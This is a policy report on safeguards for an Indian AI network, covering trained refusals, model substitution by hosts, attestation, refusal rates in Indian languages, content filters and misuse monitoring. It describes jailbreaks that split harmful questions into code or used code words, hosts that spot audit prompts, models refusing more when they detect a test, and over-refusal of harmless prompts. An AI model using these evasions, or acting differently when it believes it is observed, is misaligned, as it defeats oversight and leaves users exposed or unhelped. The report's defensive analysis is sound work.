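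Some of these safeguards sit outside the model. According to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a classifier in the earlier Fable 5 passed certain requests to a different model, Opus 4.8. In Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards lowered the model's score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic's arrangement works only while it controls who can run the weights. If it published them, anyone could run the model without Fable's classifiers and without applying for access to Mythos. An Indian model with an open-weights licence therefore can't be split into one version restricted by classifiers and another restricted by application. Its developer can train refusals and choose the training data, but any further restriction has to come from the organisations that run the model or build on it.

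### The case for putting refusals in the model

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so the developer pays for the training once and every host and app gets some protection, including small hosts that can't afford a good filter. It also works where no switch operator can intervene, such as on a user's own computer. For a government that funds models, this seems like good value, because one grant condition could provide a safeguard everywhere the model runs.

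The argument depends on four assumptions, none of which holds completely. They are that a developer can decide what to refuse without knowing who is asking, that hosts don't change the refusals, that hosts run the model they advertise, and that refusals work as well in Marathi as in English.

Deciding in advance what a model should refuse is hard, even for a company that runs its own model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic could do this after release because it controls the service. The developer of an open-weight model with badly set refusals would have to train a new version and wait for every host to adopt it.

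The model's developer also cannot tell whether a request comes from a vet or from a neighbour with a grudge. Trained refusals are therefore best for requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, such as help with building a biological weapon. When the right answer depends on who is asking, the developer should leave more of the decision to the app provider.

### What survives when someone alters the weights

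Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, including in ways that alter what the model refuses. Most such changes are part of ordinary development. For example, AI4Bharat, a research initiative at IIT Madras, made the Hindi model Airavata by further training Sarvam's OpenHathi, as Madgula (2026) notes in *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map*. Further training can change how often a model refuses even if nobody intends it to, so a safety result for one model doesn't automatically apply to models built from it.

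Ansari divides controls by where they sit, which helps to show what an alteration leaves in place.

| Where the control sits | Examples | After someone alters the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Trained refusals | It can disappear |
| In the serving software | Rules on which tools an agent may use, isolated environments for running code | It can survive, unless the same party also controls this software |
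| On the platform | A separate moderation classifier, limits per account, suspension | It survives, unless the same party also controls the platform |

An app provider that brings an altered model to a large host would still face the host's classifier and account limits. But a small host that alters a model itself also runs the serving software and chooses the filter, so it can remove all three kinds of control. Only other organisations can then apply controls. The app provider can check the answer, and a switch operator can limit or block traffic.

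Ansari's ratings look harsher than this division suggests. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains a model, and rates isolated environments and rules on an agent's actions as partial. This is because Ansari scored each mechanism as a whole, including any part that depends on the model's trained behaviour, and gave no credit in these ratings for external parts that survive retraining. Filters could work better than the ratings imply if a rulebook required hosts to run them as separate programs and the hosts were honest.

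### Hosts that run a different model

A host can serve a model that behaves differently from the published one without retraining anything. It can run an older release or a smaller model from the same family. It can also store each parameter with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation, which saves memory but can change the model's answers. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which gives hosts a strong incentive to quantise.

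*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines hosts that secretly run a different model from the one they bill for. Outsiders, who can see neither the weights nor the machines, have trouble catching them. A dishonest host can also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the real model, or switch between the two models at random.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes the mixing strategy with a single number, ρ, the probability that the host answers a request with the substitute. If ρ is 0.05, an auditor who sends 100 prompts gets about five substitute answers but doesn't know which five. The auditor can download the advertised model and calculate each answer token's probability under that model. Answers from a different model should contain more tokens that the advertised model would rarely produce.

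An honest host's outputs may differ from those of a reference copy because hosts choose their own standing instructions, software and sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Hosts usually don't document these choices. A mismatch with one reference copy is therefore a reason to question the host, but it does not prove fraud.

An audit by Gao and colleagues gives some idea of how common mismatches are. They compared text from hosted versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models with the output of the reference weights, using a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that a third of the hosted versions deviated. Quantisation or unusual settings could explain many of these cases, and the audit measured differences in text rather than a loss of refusals. Still, the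 figure is high enough that an app provider shouldn't assume that a model's name guarantees its behaviour.

*One Token Is Enough* proposes a cheaper check. Language models are bad at choosing numbers at random, and each overuses different ones, so the pattern across many one-token answers can identify a model. A registry operator could run this test through an ordinary app account. However, an altered copy that differs from the original mainly in its refusals might produce the same pattern. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) cautions more generally that audits based only on output are often not very robust, because similar models behave very similarly.

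### Certifying the weights and attesting the machine

Certification would establish how a particular set of weights behaves. An independent laboratory could test a model in Marathi as well as English and publish the results with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes the weights. Attestation would establish that a host's machine is running those weights. For the farmer's question, the two could work together like this:

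1. The host loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot normally inspect or alter.
2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot copy.
3. The app provider or the switch operator verifies the signature and looks for the hash on the laboratory's list.
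4. If the hash is there, the question goes to that host. If not, the app uses another one.

Attestation alone would let the app provider confirm which model was running, but not how well it refused harmful requests. Certification would cover that, but without attestation a host could display a certificate for one model and run another.

Companies' existing evaluation reports don't fill the gap. According to Ansari, no vendor of evaluation tools signs the results cryptographically. A capable adversary could skip the test, submit a different model or alter the report.

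Attestation has better prospects. Ansari rates only attestation and the cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls as adequate against a moderately capable deployer. Ansari also rates attestation as adequate against someone of similar ability who retrains a model, because a change in the weights shows up in the attestation evidence. Cloud companies already rent out suitable hardware, but none of the four vendors Ansari studied gives this evidence to customers who only send requests to a model. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away. A certificate for each answer would take roughly five to ten years, as would cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer. Those proofs currently need far too much computation for large models.

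Certification would also have drawbacks. Quantising a model changes its hash, so the laboratory would have to test each quantised version that hosts want to use. A small host with older processors might not qualify. The hash also has to cover the serving software, or a host could pass the check and then add instructions that weaken the refusals.

In the meantime, the rulebook could require hosts to declare each model's version, bits per parameter and default settings. Inspectors could then test hosts without warning through ordinary accounts, and admission control would deal with a host that lied. Developers may help, since bad copies damage their reputations. Moonshot's research pages, for example, list a Kimi Vendor Verifier.

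### Refusals in Indian languages

Even an unaltered model may not refuse equally well in every language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four models refused harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, with cues that suggested either real use or a test. These are the refusal rates, in per cent, when the cue suggested real use:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
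|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 76.9 |

Kannada, the remaining language, produced the sharpest contrast. Qwen3-32B refused 63.8% of harmful prompts in Kannada, so it let through 36.2% of them, nearly twice its English figure of 19.1%. Gemma went the other way and refused 93% in Kannada, far more than in English. A regulator therefore can't estimate a model's safety in Kannada by taking the English score and subtracting a standard amount. Sarvam-M, the Indian model, was the steadiest across the languages in the table. (A missed refusal isn't always a harmful answer, since a model that writes poor Kannada may also give useless instructions.)

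When the prompt made it explicit that this was an evaluation, refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. Qwen3-32B's refusal rate in Kannada, for example, rose from 63.8% to 88.9%. For both Qwen models, the increase was largest in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, the languages in which they refused least often in apparent real use. A certification laboratory whose test was easy to recognise would therefore overstate the protection these models give, especially to speakers of those three languages.

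In another recent test, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), all five models refused every harmful request in every Indian language tested. Yet one of them, Sarvam-M, let through roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in the other study. The difference probably comes from the prompts and the size of the test. If a model refuses all of 20 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it refuses all of 80, the upper limit falls to about 4%. The researchers want sets of at least 80 prompts for a closer look at each language.

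Needless refusals vary by language too. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, Mixtral and Qwen models refused harmless prompts disproportionately often in Tamil, Odia and Bengali. Several established models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, gave safe answers less often in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. A farmer who writes in Odia could therefore get less help with an ordinary pesticide question and less protection from a dangerous answer. Training a model to refuse more often would reduce unsafe answers but increase needless refusals, so a certificate should report both rates for each language.

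### Who should write the refusal policy

Raters judge a model's answers using guidelines that somebody has to write. When taxpayers fund the model, they have a good claim to see and influence those guidelines.

Some companies already publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the app developer's, then the user's. The developer can change many defaults but cannot override certain limits. A publicly funded Indian model could work similarly, with a short list of fixed refusals and wide freedom for app providers to adjust the rest. A veterinary app could then discuss lethal doses while a children's app avoided them. If the model's weights are open, however, people can alter a copy and change even the fixed refusals.

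Some developers have also looked beyond their own staff when setting the policy. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss public model, wrote a Swiss AI Charter based on the country's constitutional values and used it to train the model's answers on controversial topics. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained one on the result. The American project gathered a wider range of opinion, but neither project had to cover a country like India, which has 22 scheduled languages.

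An Indian policy would also need local content, because a foreign developer may not think to train a model to refuse requests for scripts that trick pensioners into revealing their UPI PINs. *Inspect India Evals* tested the same five models on scenarios involving Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker, the government's store for digital documents. Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M responded safely every time, Qwen 2.5 32B 60% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and DeepSeek-R1 14B 20%. Every score is a multiple of 20%, so the test may have contained as few as five scenarios, and the ranking could easily change with more.

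The government knows these frauds well, but it shouldn't write the whole policy. *IndicSafe* found the greatest caution on political and religious prompts, where more than 60% of responses were unsafe or refusals. A ministry that controlled the guidelines could extend that caution to criticism of itself. Users might never notice, because a refusal trained into the weights produces no blocking order to challenge in court.

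A better arrangement would make refusal compulsory only for requests for help with serious acts that are already illegal, such as poisoning and fraud. An independent body that included speakers of the main languages could turn that list into guidelines and test prompts, publishing the guidelines but keeping some of the prompts secret. The IndiaAI Mission could make compliance a condition of its grants, since most of its subsidy already goes to model developers. If a funded model then refused to discuss a minister's record, anyone could use the published guidelines to show that no rule required the refusal.

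## Filters on requests and answers

A host that runs an open-weight model can't count on the model's trained refusals, but it can add a separate filter for requests, answers or both. The filter's operator can correct its mistakes without retraining the model.

### Scores, thresholds and streamed answers

Most filters are classifiers, small models that learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose the cotton farmer's question about a sprayer scores 0.04, the question about poisoning a neighbour's well scores 0.97, and a vet's question about the dose that would kill a cow scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would block the vet's question. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let it through, but would also let through a poisoner's question if it were worded like the vet's.

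Some filters score severity separately from probability. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a user asks for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter scores the answer 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, rates both as medium, and blocks the answer at the strictest setting.

An input filter checks the request before the model starts to answer, and an output filter checks the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past both filters at Anthropic. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and asked the model to put them together. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless when checked without the request. Anthropic's researchers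 then tried an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Paid attackers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as they had with the separate filters.

Output filters also have to judge unfinished answers, because most chatbots stream their text to the user as the model generates it. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two options for customers. By default, the filter checks each piece of the answer before releasing it, which adds some delay. Customers can instead have each piece sent immediately and checked in the background, but users may then see some harmful text before the filter stops the rest. For agents, AWS checks every 50 characters unless the customer sets a longer interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). An app that reads its answers aloud, like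 the farmer's, has good reason to accept the delay.

### Who sets the threshold in four commercial services

AWS leaves most of the choices to its customers. They set the filter's strength separately for prompts and answers, as AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes. At the highest strength, the filter blocks text even when its confidence that the text is harmful is low. Customers can also test their settings in a "detect mode", which reports what the filter would have caught without blocking anything, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

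OpenAI's moderation service leaves even blocking to the app. It returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, and OpenAI's *Moderation* tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Developers can now get the scores with an answer instead of making a separate call. But if the app streams the answer, the answer's scores arrive only when it is complete, and the user may have read it by then. The service also doesn't classify audio, so the farmer's app would have to send it a transcript.

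The service is free, which would appeal to a small Indian app provider, but its accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores that combine how much harmful text the model finds with how often its flags are right, where 1 is perfect. They range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Advice on illegal acts, the category closest to the well question, scores 0.747. These tests date from September 2024.

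Anthropic sets the thresholds, and customers can't turn the filters off. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the app receives a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The app can therefore tell a block from the model's own refusal, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin".

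Google lets customers set thresholds for its filters on hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, which have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers can't adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says every Gemini model also has permanent protections against severe harms such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

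| Service | Who sets the threshold | If the customer does nothing | On streamed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The customer | No customer-defined filter applies | Holds each piece, or checks while sending |
| OpenAI's moderation service | The app provider, using OpenAI's scores | The app gets no scores | Scores arrive after the full answer |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | The filters are on | Can stop an answer midway |
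| Google | The customer for four categories, Google for the rest | Only the fixed protections apply | Can stop an answer midway |

An open-weight model on an Indian host comes with none of these services, so someone in the stack has to supply the filter and choose its threshold. Google's approach is the most useful precedent for a rulebook because it combines a short list of compulsory filters with settings that app providers control.

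### How well strong classifiers work

To train its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing what to allow and block, then generated training examples from it. According to *Exstill* (2026), the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real queries and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

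For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues had human attackers look for one method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model compared each answer with an unprotected model's answer. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if its answers had at least half as much detail as the unprotected model's on more than five questions.

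| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Real queries refused | Cost of the filter, with the older design at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

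The system in the last row starts with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model calculates as it processes text). Because the model has already calculated these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Training a probe for streamed answers is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If every position counted equally, the probe would learn to score those openings as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get z_t at position t, then weight the training error there in proportion to exp(z_t/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with higher averaged scores therefore count more. The averaging also prevents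 a single odd word from stopping an answer.

The cost saving is the most convincing result. If the older design cost about as much as the first version, the new one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If testers had found high-risk attacks at the same rate as they did against the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models also differed, and some of the later tests used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked against the two-classifier system on all eight questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

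Google has deployed probes against hacking requests in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that using a probe and referring only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and the paper's new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the filter.

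A probe from the AI company Reflection AI would suit hosts that run their own software. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes building it into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking sessions, against 72.7% for a copy of Kimi K3 that read the text. Both had thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe lowered output speed by 0.6% in one test, although it needed an extra GPU. In a replay of recorded attacks, it cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower rate counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, so a user reading a streamed answer might still have seen part of it.

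These results favour the host over the switch, because only the host has access to the activations. They also mean more work for a host with a large catalogue. A probe learns from one model's activations, so the host would need a separate probe for each model and would have to test it again after altering the weights. (All these filters can miss a plan that someone spreads over many sessions, which is why Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends keeping records for a time.)

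### The same filter at the app, the host and the switch

Suppose the rulebook requires a text filter for questions about poisoning people. The same filter could run in any of three places, with different results.

| | App provider | Model host | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows the app's purpose and often the user | Has the conversation and the app's instructions | Has the same text as the host, if it can read it |
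| Readable text | Always | Always | Only if apps don't encrypt it for the host |
| Delay | The app can choose which answers wait | Small, because the check runs beside the model | Every call waits, even if the host checks again |
| Consistency | Each provider can choose differently | The same for all of one host's customers | The same across the network |

A filter at the switch is technically practical. Companies already put gateways between their apps and the models they use, and agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails* explains how such a gateway can apply AWS's filter to a model hosted anywhere. A national switch would do this for every member.

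The gateway's operator has to decide what happens to requests when the filter breaks down. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* includes a sample configuration that blocks a request if the filter doesn't respond within two seconds. At one company, this might inconvenience a few thousand people. At a national switch, the same setting would stop every AI app on the network if the filter broke, while letting requests through unfiltered would allow all harmful ones until someone repaired it. Failures at individual hosts would do less damage, and apps could move to another host during repairs.

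The prompt that reaches the host or the switch is not reliable evidence of an app's purpose. The instruction "You are an assistant for veterinary surgeons" ought to make a question about lethal doses less alarming, but a dishonest app provider can write the same sentence. The switch operator could instead record each app's purpose when the app joins and set looser thresholds for verified veterinary apps. A filter at the switch or the host could then rely on that record rather than the prompt.

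### What encryption would hide from the switch

The switch could still filter text sent with ordinary web encryption, because it decrypts the farmer's question when it arrives from the app and encrypts it again before sending it to the host. With end-to-end encryption, the app encrypts the text with the host's public key before sending it, and only the host can decrypt it. The host then encrypts the answer so that only the app can read it.

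The switch could still detect which app made the call, which model it requested, when, and roughly how long the messages were. The host could report token counts for billing. But the switch could not read the question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents or the answer, so a content filter there could not distinguish the farmer's question from the poisoner's.

The operator could ask hosts to run the filter and send back a signed result, but it would have to trust them to do so honestly. It could also run its own filter inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that attestation relies on. The app would send its text only after checking which filter the hardware was running. This would keep the text from the operator's staff, but it would add delay and require special hardware. It wouldn't settle who may change the list of blocked subjects, although apps could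 detect that the filter had changed.

The rulebook has to choose between these designs early, because the choice determines which layers can apply rules about content.

### False alarms at UPI's scale

UPI's roughly 20 billion transactions a month come to about 670 million a day. If an Indian AI network handled as many calls and one in 100,000 were harmful, it would receive about 6,700 harmful calls a day. A filter that caught 95% of these and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless calls would stop about 6,400 harmful calls a day. It would also block about 670,000 harmless ones, or about 105 for each harmful call it stopped.

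Let p be the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is then

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

With these figures, 0.94% of flagged calls are harmful. Catching every harmful call would raise that share only to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate affects the share far more than the detection rate does, because it applies to nearly all the traffic.

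Even a very good filter would refuse mostly harmless calls on this network. If Anthropic's newest system refused 0.05% of calls, it would refuse 335,000 a day. At most 6,700 of those could be harmful, so at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. This share depends heavily on the assumed rate of harm. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, about 49% of the original filter's blocks would be correct. An operator could run a filter in something like AWS's detect mode for a few weeks and have people check a sample of the results before blocking anyone.

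A second check would help a great deal. Suppose a stronger classifier re-examines only the calls that the filter flags, and confirms the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Only about one call in 1,000 would have to wait for this second check.

Narrower categories would also help, because fewer harmless questions lie near the boundary. Suppose a short list covers only half of the harmful calls but cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.005%. The table shows daily results for each arrangement, counting harmful calls off the list as missed.

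| Arrangement | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad filter | 6,365 | 335 | 670,000 | 0.9% |
| Broad filter and second check | 6,047 | 653 | 6,700 | 47% |
| Short list | 3,183 | 3,517 | 33,500 | 9% |
| Short list and second check | 3,023 | 3,677 | 335 | 90% |

The most doubtful assumption is that the second check would wrongly confirm only 1% of the harmless calls it receives. The first filter has already wrongly flagged these calls, such as vets' questions about lethal doses, and a similar classifier may well make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of them, the broad arrangement would still block 134,000 harmless calls a day, and only about 4% of its blocks would be correct. The two checks should therefore work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that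 a probe and a separate classifier agreed less with each other than two separate classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks. People could not do the second check on the broad filter's output, because at a minute per call it would take about 1,400 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Anthropic's experience with biology shows that narrowing a filter can work. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut biology blocks by 85% by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting outside experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version still generally caught harmful requests.

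False alarms also affect some people much more than others. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% in tests that the safeguards affected. An Indian filter for poisons could have a tiny average error rate and still infuriate vets, toxicologists and cotton farmers.

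The harm from a mistaken block also depends on what happens next. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Anthropic's apps usually pass a blocked Fable request to a less capable model, so the user often still gets an answer. A switch could reroute flagged requests in the same way. Rerouting makes sense when the danger comes from a model's exceptional skill, as in advanced hacking, but less sense for the well question, which a much weaker model might also answer.

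### The objection to one national filter

A filter that can block questions about poison can also block questions about a protest, a riot or a minister's finances. If it sits at the switch, whoever controls it decides what everyone on the network may ask, and users can't avoid it by moving to another app. The operator could add a subject overnight, whereas changing what a model refuses would require a new training run. False alarms make this worse because, when 99% of blocks are mistakes, users can't easily tell a political block from a mistaken block on a question about pesticide.

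India's law on blocking online content partly supports the objection. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order blocking on grounds such as national security and public order, and the 2009 blocking rules made such requests confidential. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the section, partly because the government must record reasons that people can challenge in court. A classifier produces a score rather than reasons. It also acts on private questions, whereas a blocking order usually concerns something already published.

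Defenders of a common filter can reply that its categories should be public. The constitution of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight multilingual filter, shows what a published rule might contain. It sets out both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to protect, including journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. Users also need to know when a rule has affected them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for a Fable 5 safeguard that had limited help with developing advanced AI models without users being told, and that the company agreed to make it visible.

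Publishing the filter's categories wouldn't be enough on its own, because the threshold and training examples determine what it blocks under each one. A harmless-sounding rule against "incitement" could block most questions about a farmers' march. Outside testers would need to try the filter on political questions in each major language and publish how often it blocked them.

Courts could provide another safeguard by deciding whether a category is lawful and whether the filter's measured error rate is proportionate to the harm. For that, they would need users to be notified each time the filter blocks something, and totals to be published for each category. A quick appeals office would have to handle individual mistakes, because no court could hear 670,000 complaints a day and a farmer who needs a dose this afternoon can't wait for a judgment.

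The best reply is to keep the compulsory list short and leave everything else to app providers. The list might cover child sexual abuse material, help with weapons of mass destruction and a few other serious crimes. A short list would also remove most of the false alarms. In the example, the broad filter catches more harmful calls but blocks 670,000 harmless ones a day, compared with 335 for the short list with a second check. Hosts' and apps' own controls would have to handle the harmful calls that the list leaves out.

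Short lists can grow, so changing this one should require an act of Parliament rather than an instruction from a ministry to the switch operator. It would also help if hosts ran the compulsory filter on text that the switch can't read. A government could still press every host to block a new subject, but it would need the cooperation of many companies, any of which might object or talk to a journalist. However, filtering would be less consistent across the network, because hosts would apply the same list with different filters. Inspectors could limit the differences by sending every host the same test questions and publishing the results.

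## Monitoring for misuse across many requests

A filter checks each request separately, which works for a question about poisoning a well but not for most fraud. Suppose someone asks a model to translate a short message into Marathi: "Your crop insurance claim is approved. Call this number today to receive the money." Insurers send such messages every day, so a filter should allow it. But suppose forty accounts request 3,000 versions in a week, in the names of six insurers, all with the same phone number. Each message still looks ordinary, but together they are almost certainly an attempt to defraud farmers.

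Monitoring looks for patterns like this in the records of many requests. The service stores each request, links those that seem to come from the same person or group, and compares them. Software flags unusual sets of requests, and a person often checks a flag before the service acts on it. Monitoring requires the service to keep everyone's requests for a while, including the cotton farmer's question, which a filter could discard right after scoring it.

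A monitor can compare texts by cutting them into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. If A and B are the sets of shingles in two texts, their similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. A twelve-word message has ten three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the two versions share seven of thirteen distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.54. Unrelated messages usually share none. Google Cloud creates anonymised shingles when it monitors Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), one of its restricted models. The method can't match a Marathi message with its Tamil translation, so a monitor needs other clues too, such as the shared phone number.

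### Campaigns that monitoring has found

Before ChatGPT's release, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) explored how companies that sell access to AI services, such as facial recognition and translation, could uncover misuse by their customers. The paper considered which patterns of use might justify a closer look and raised some of the legal and technical problems with doing so. Its focus on customers remains useful because the customer is often an app provider, and some app providers misuse the AI themselves.

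Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio based in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write as the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. There is no good reason for a filter to block a single friendly message from a dating app. A check run by the app provider would also have been useless, because the provider was the studio running the deception.

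Outside information can matter as much as a company's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to translate messages, create false identities and support romance, gambling and investment scams. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to message their targets, and later shared information with other companies and the authorities. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not establish how much money they lost.

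Monitoring can also detect political campaigns that spread ordinary opinions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely believe this, so the comments alone were not proof of a campaign. The accounts requesting them wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds and uploaded a report on how to avoid detection by social media companies. Most of the resulting posts attracted little or no attention.

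Many cases of misuse are known. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it included only bans with enough detail to study. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. This supports keeping records as well as filtering. But the companies choose which cases to publish and cannot count the ones they missed, so their reports don't show what share of all misuse their monitoring catches.

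### Who can link a record to a person

Each party in the stack holds a different part of the evidence about the insurance fraud.

| Party | Records that could reveal misuse | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|
| App provider | Conversations, login times, complaints from users | Direct, through a phone number or login |
| Switch operator | Time, app, model, host and length of each call, and the text if unencrypted | Needs the app provider's help |
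| Model host | Prompts, answers, filter scores, the app's key | Needs the app provider's help, unless the text contains a name or number |
| Compute provider | Machine-hours and bills | None, since it knows only the host |
| Registry operator | Members' details, perhaps their lookups | None, since it knows only member organisations |
| Model developer | Nothing, unless the host shares records | None |

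A host that knows only the app's key can't tell whether 3,000 messages came from one fraudster or 3,000 farmers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends, but does not require, that apps attach a safety identifier, a string that stays the same for each user, to each request. The app creates the identifier by hashing a username or email address, which produces a code that doesn't directly reveal the original. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one user and is less likely to cut off the whole app.

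Ordinary hashing would protect Indian users poorly if apps applied it to phone numbers. Indian mobile numbers have ten digits and begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9, so there are at most 4 billion of them. One graphics card can hash them all in seconds, which is enough to build a table linking each identifier to its phone number. If the app instead calculates a keyed hash, HMAC(k, phone number), nobody can build that table without the secret key k.

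The choice of key also determines how widely anyone can track a user. If every app has its own key, the same farmer has a different identifier in each, so a host can link the farmer's requests only within one app. A key shared by all apps lets a host link requests across them, but one leak of that key exposes the users of every app. To track repeat offenders across apps without this risk, a network needs a separate body to hold the key.

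Free choice among hosts creates another gap, because each host sees only the requests that reach it. A pattern that would be obvious in the combined record may be too faint to notice in any one host's records. This can happen even when no one is trying to hide, because apps change hosts for price or speed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one model. India's plans would make it easy to change hosts, which is good for competition but widens this gap.

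### What AI services keep, and for how long

Most large services now keep at least some text for safety, but they differ in how they select it.

| Service | What it keeps for monitoring | Usual limit | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts, answers and classifier results | 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves |
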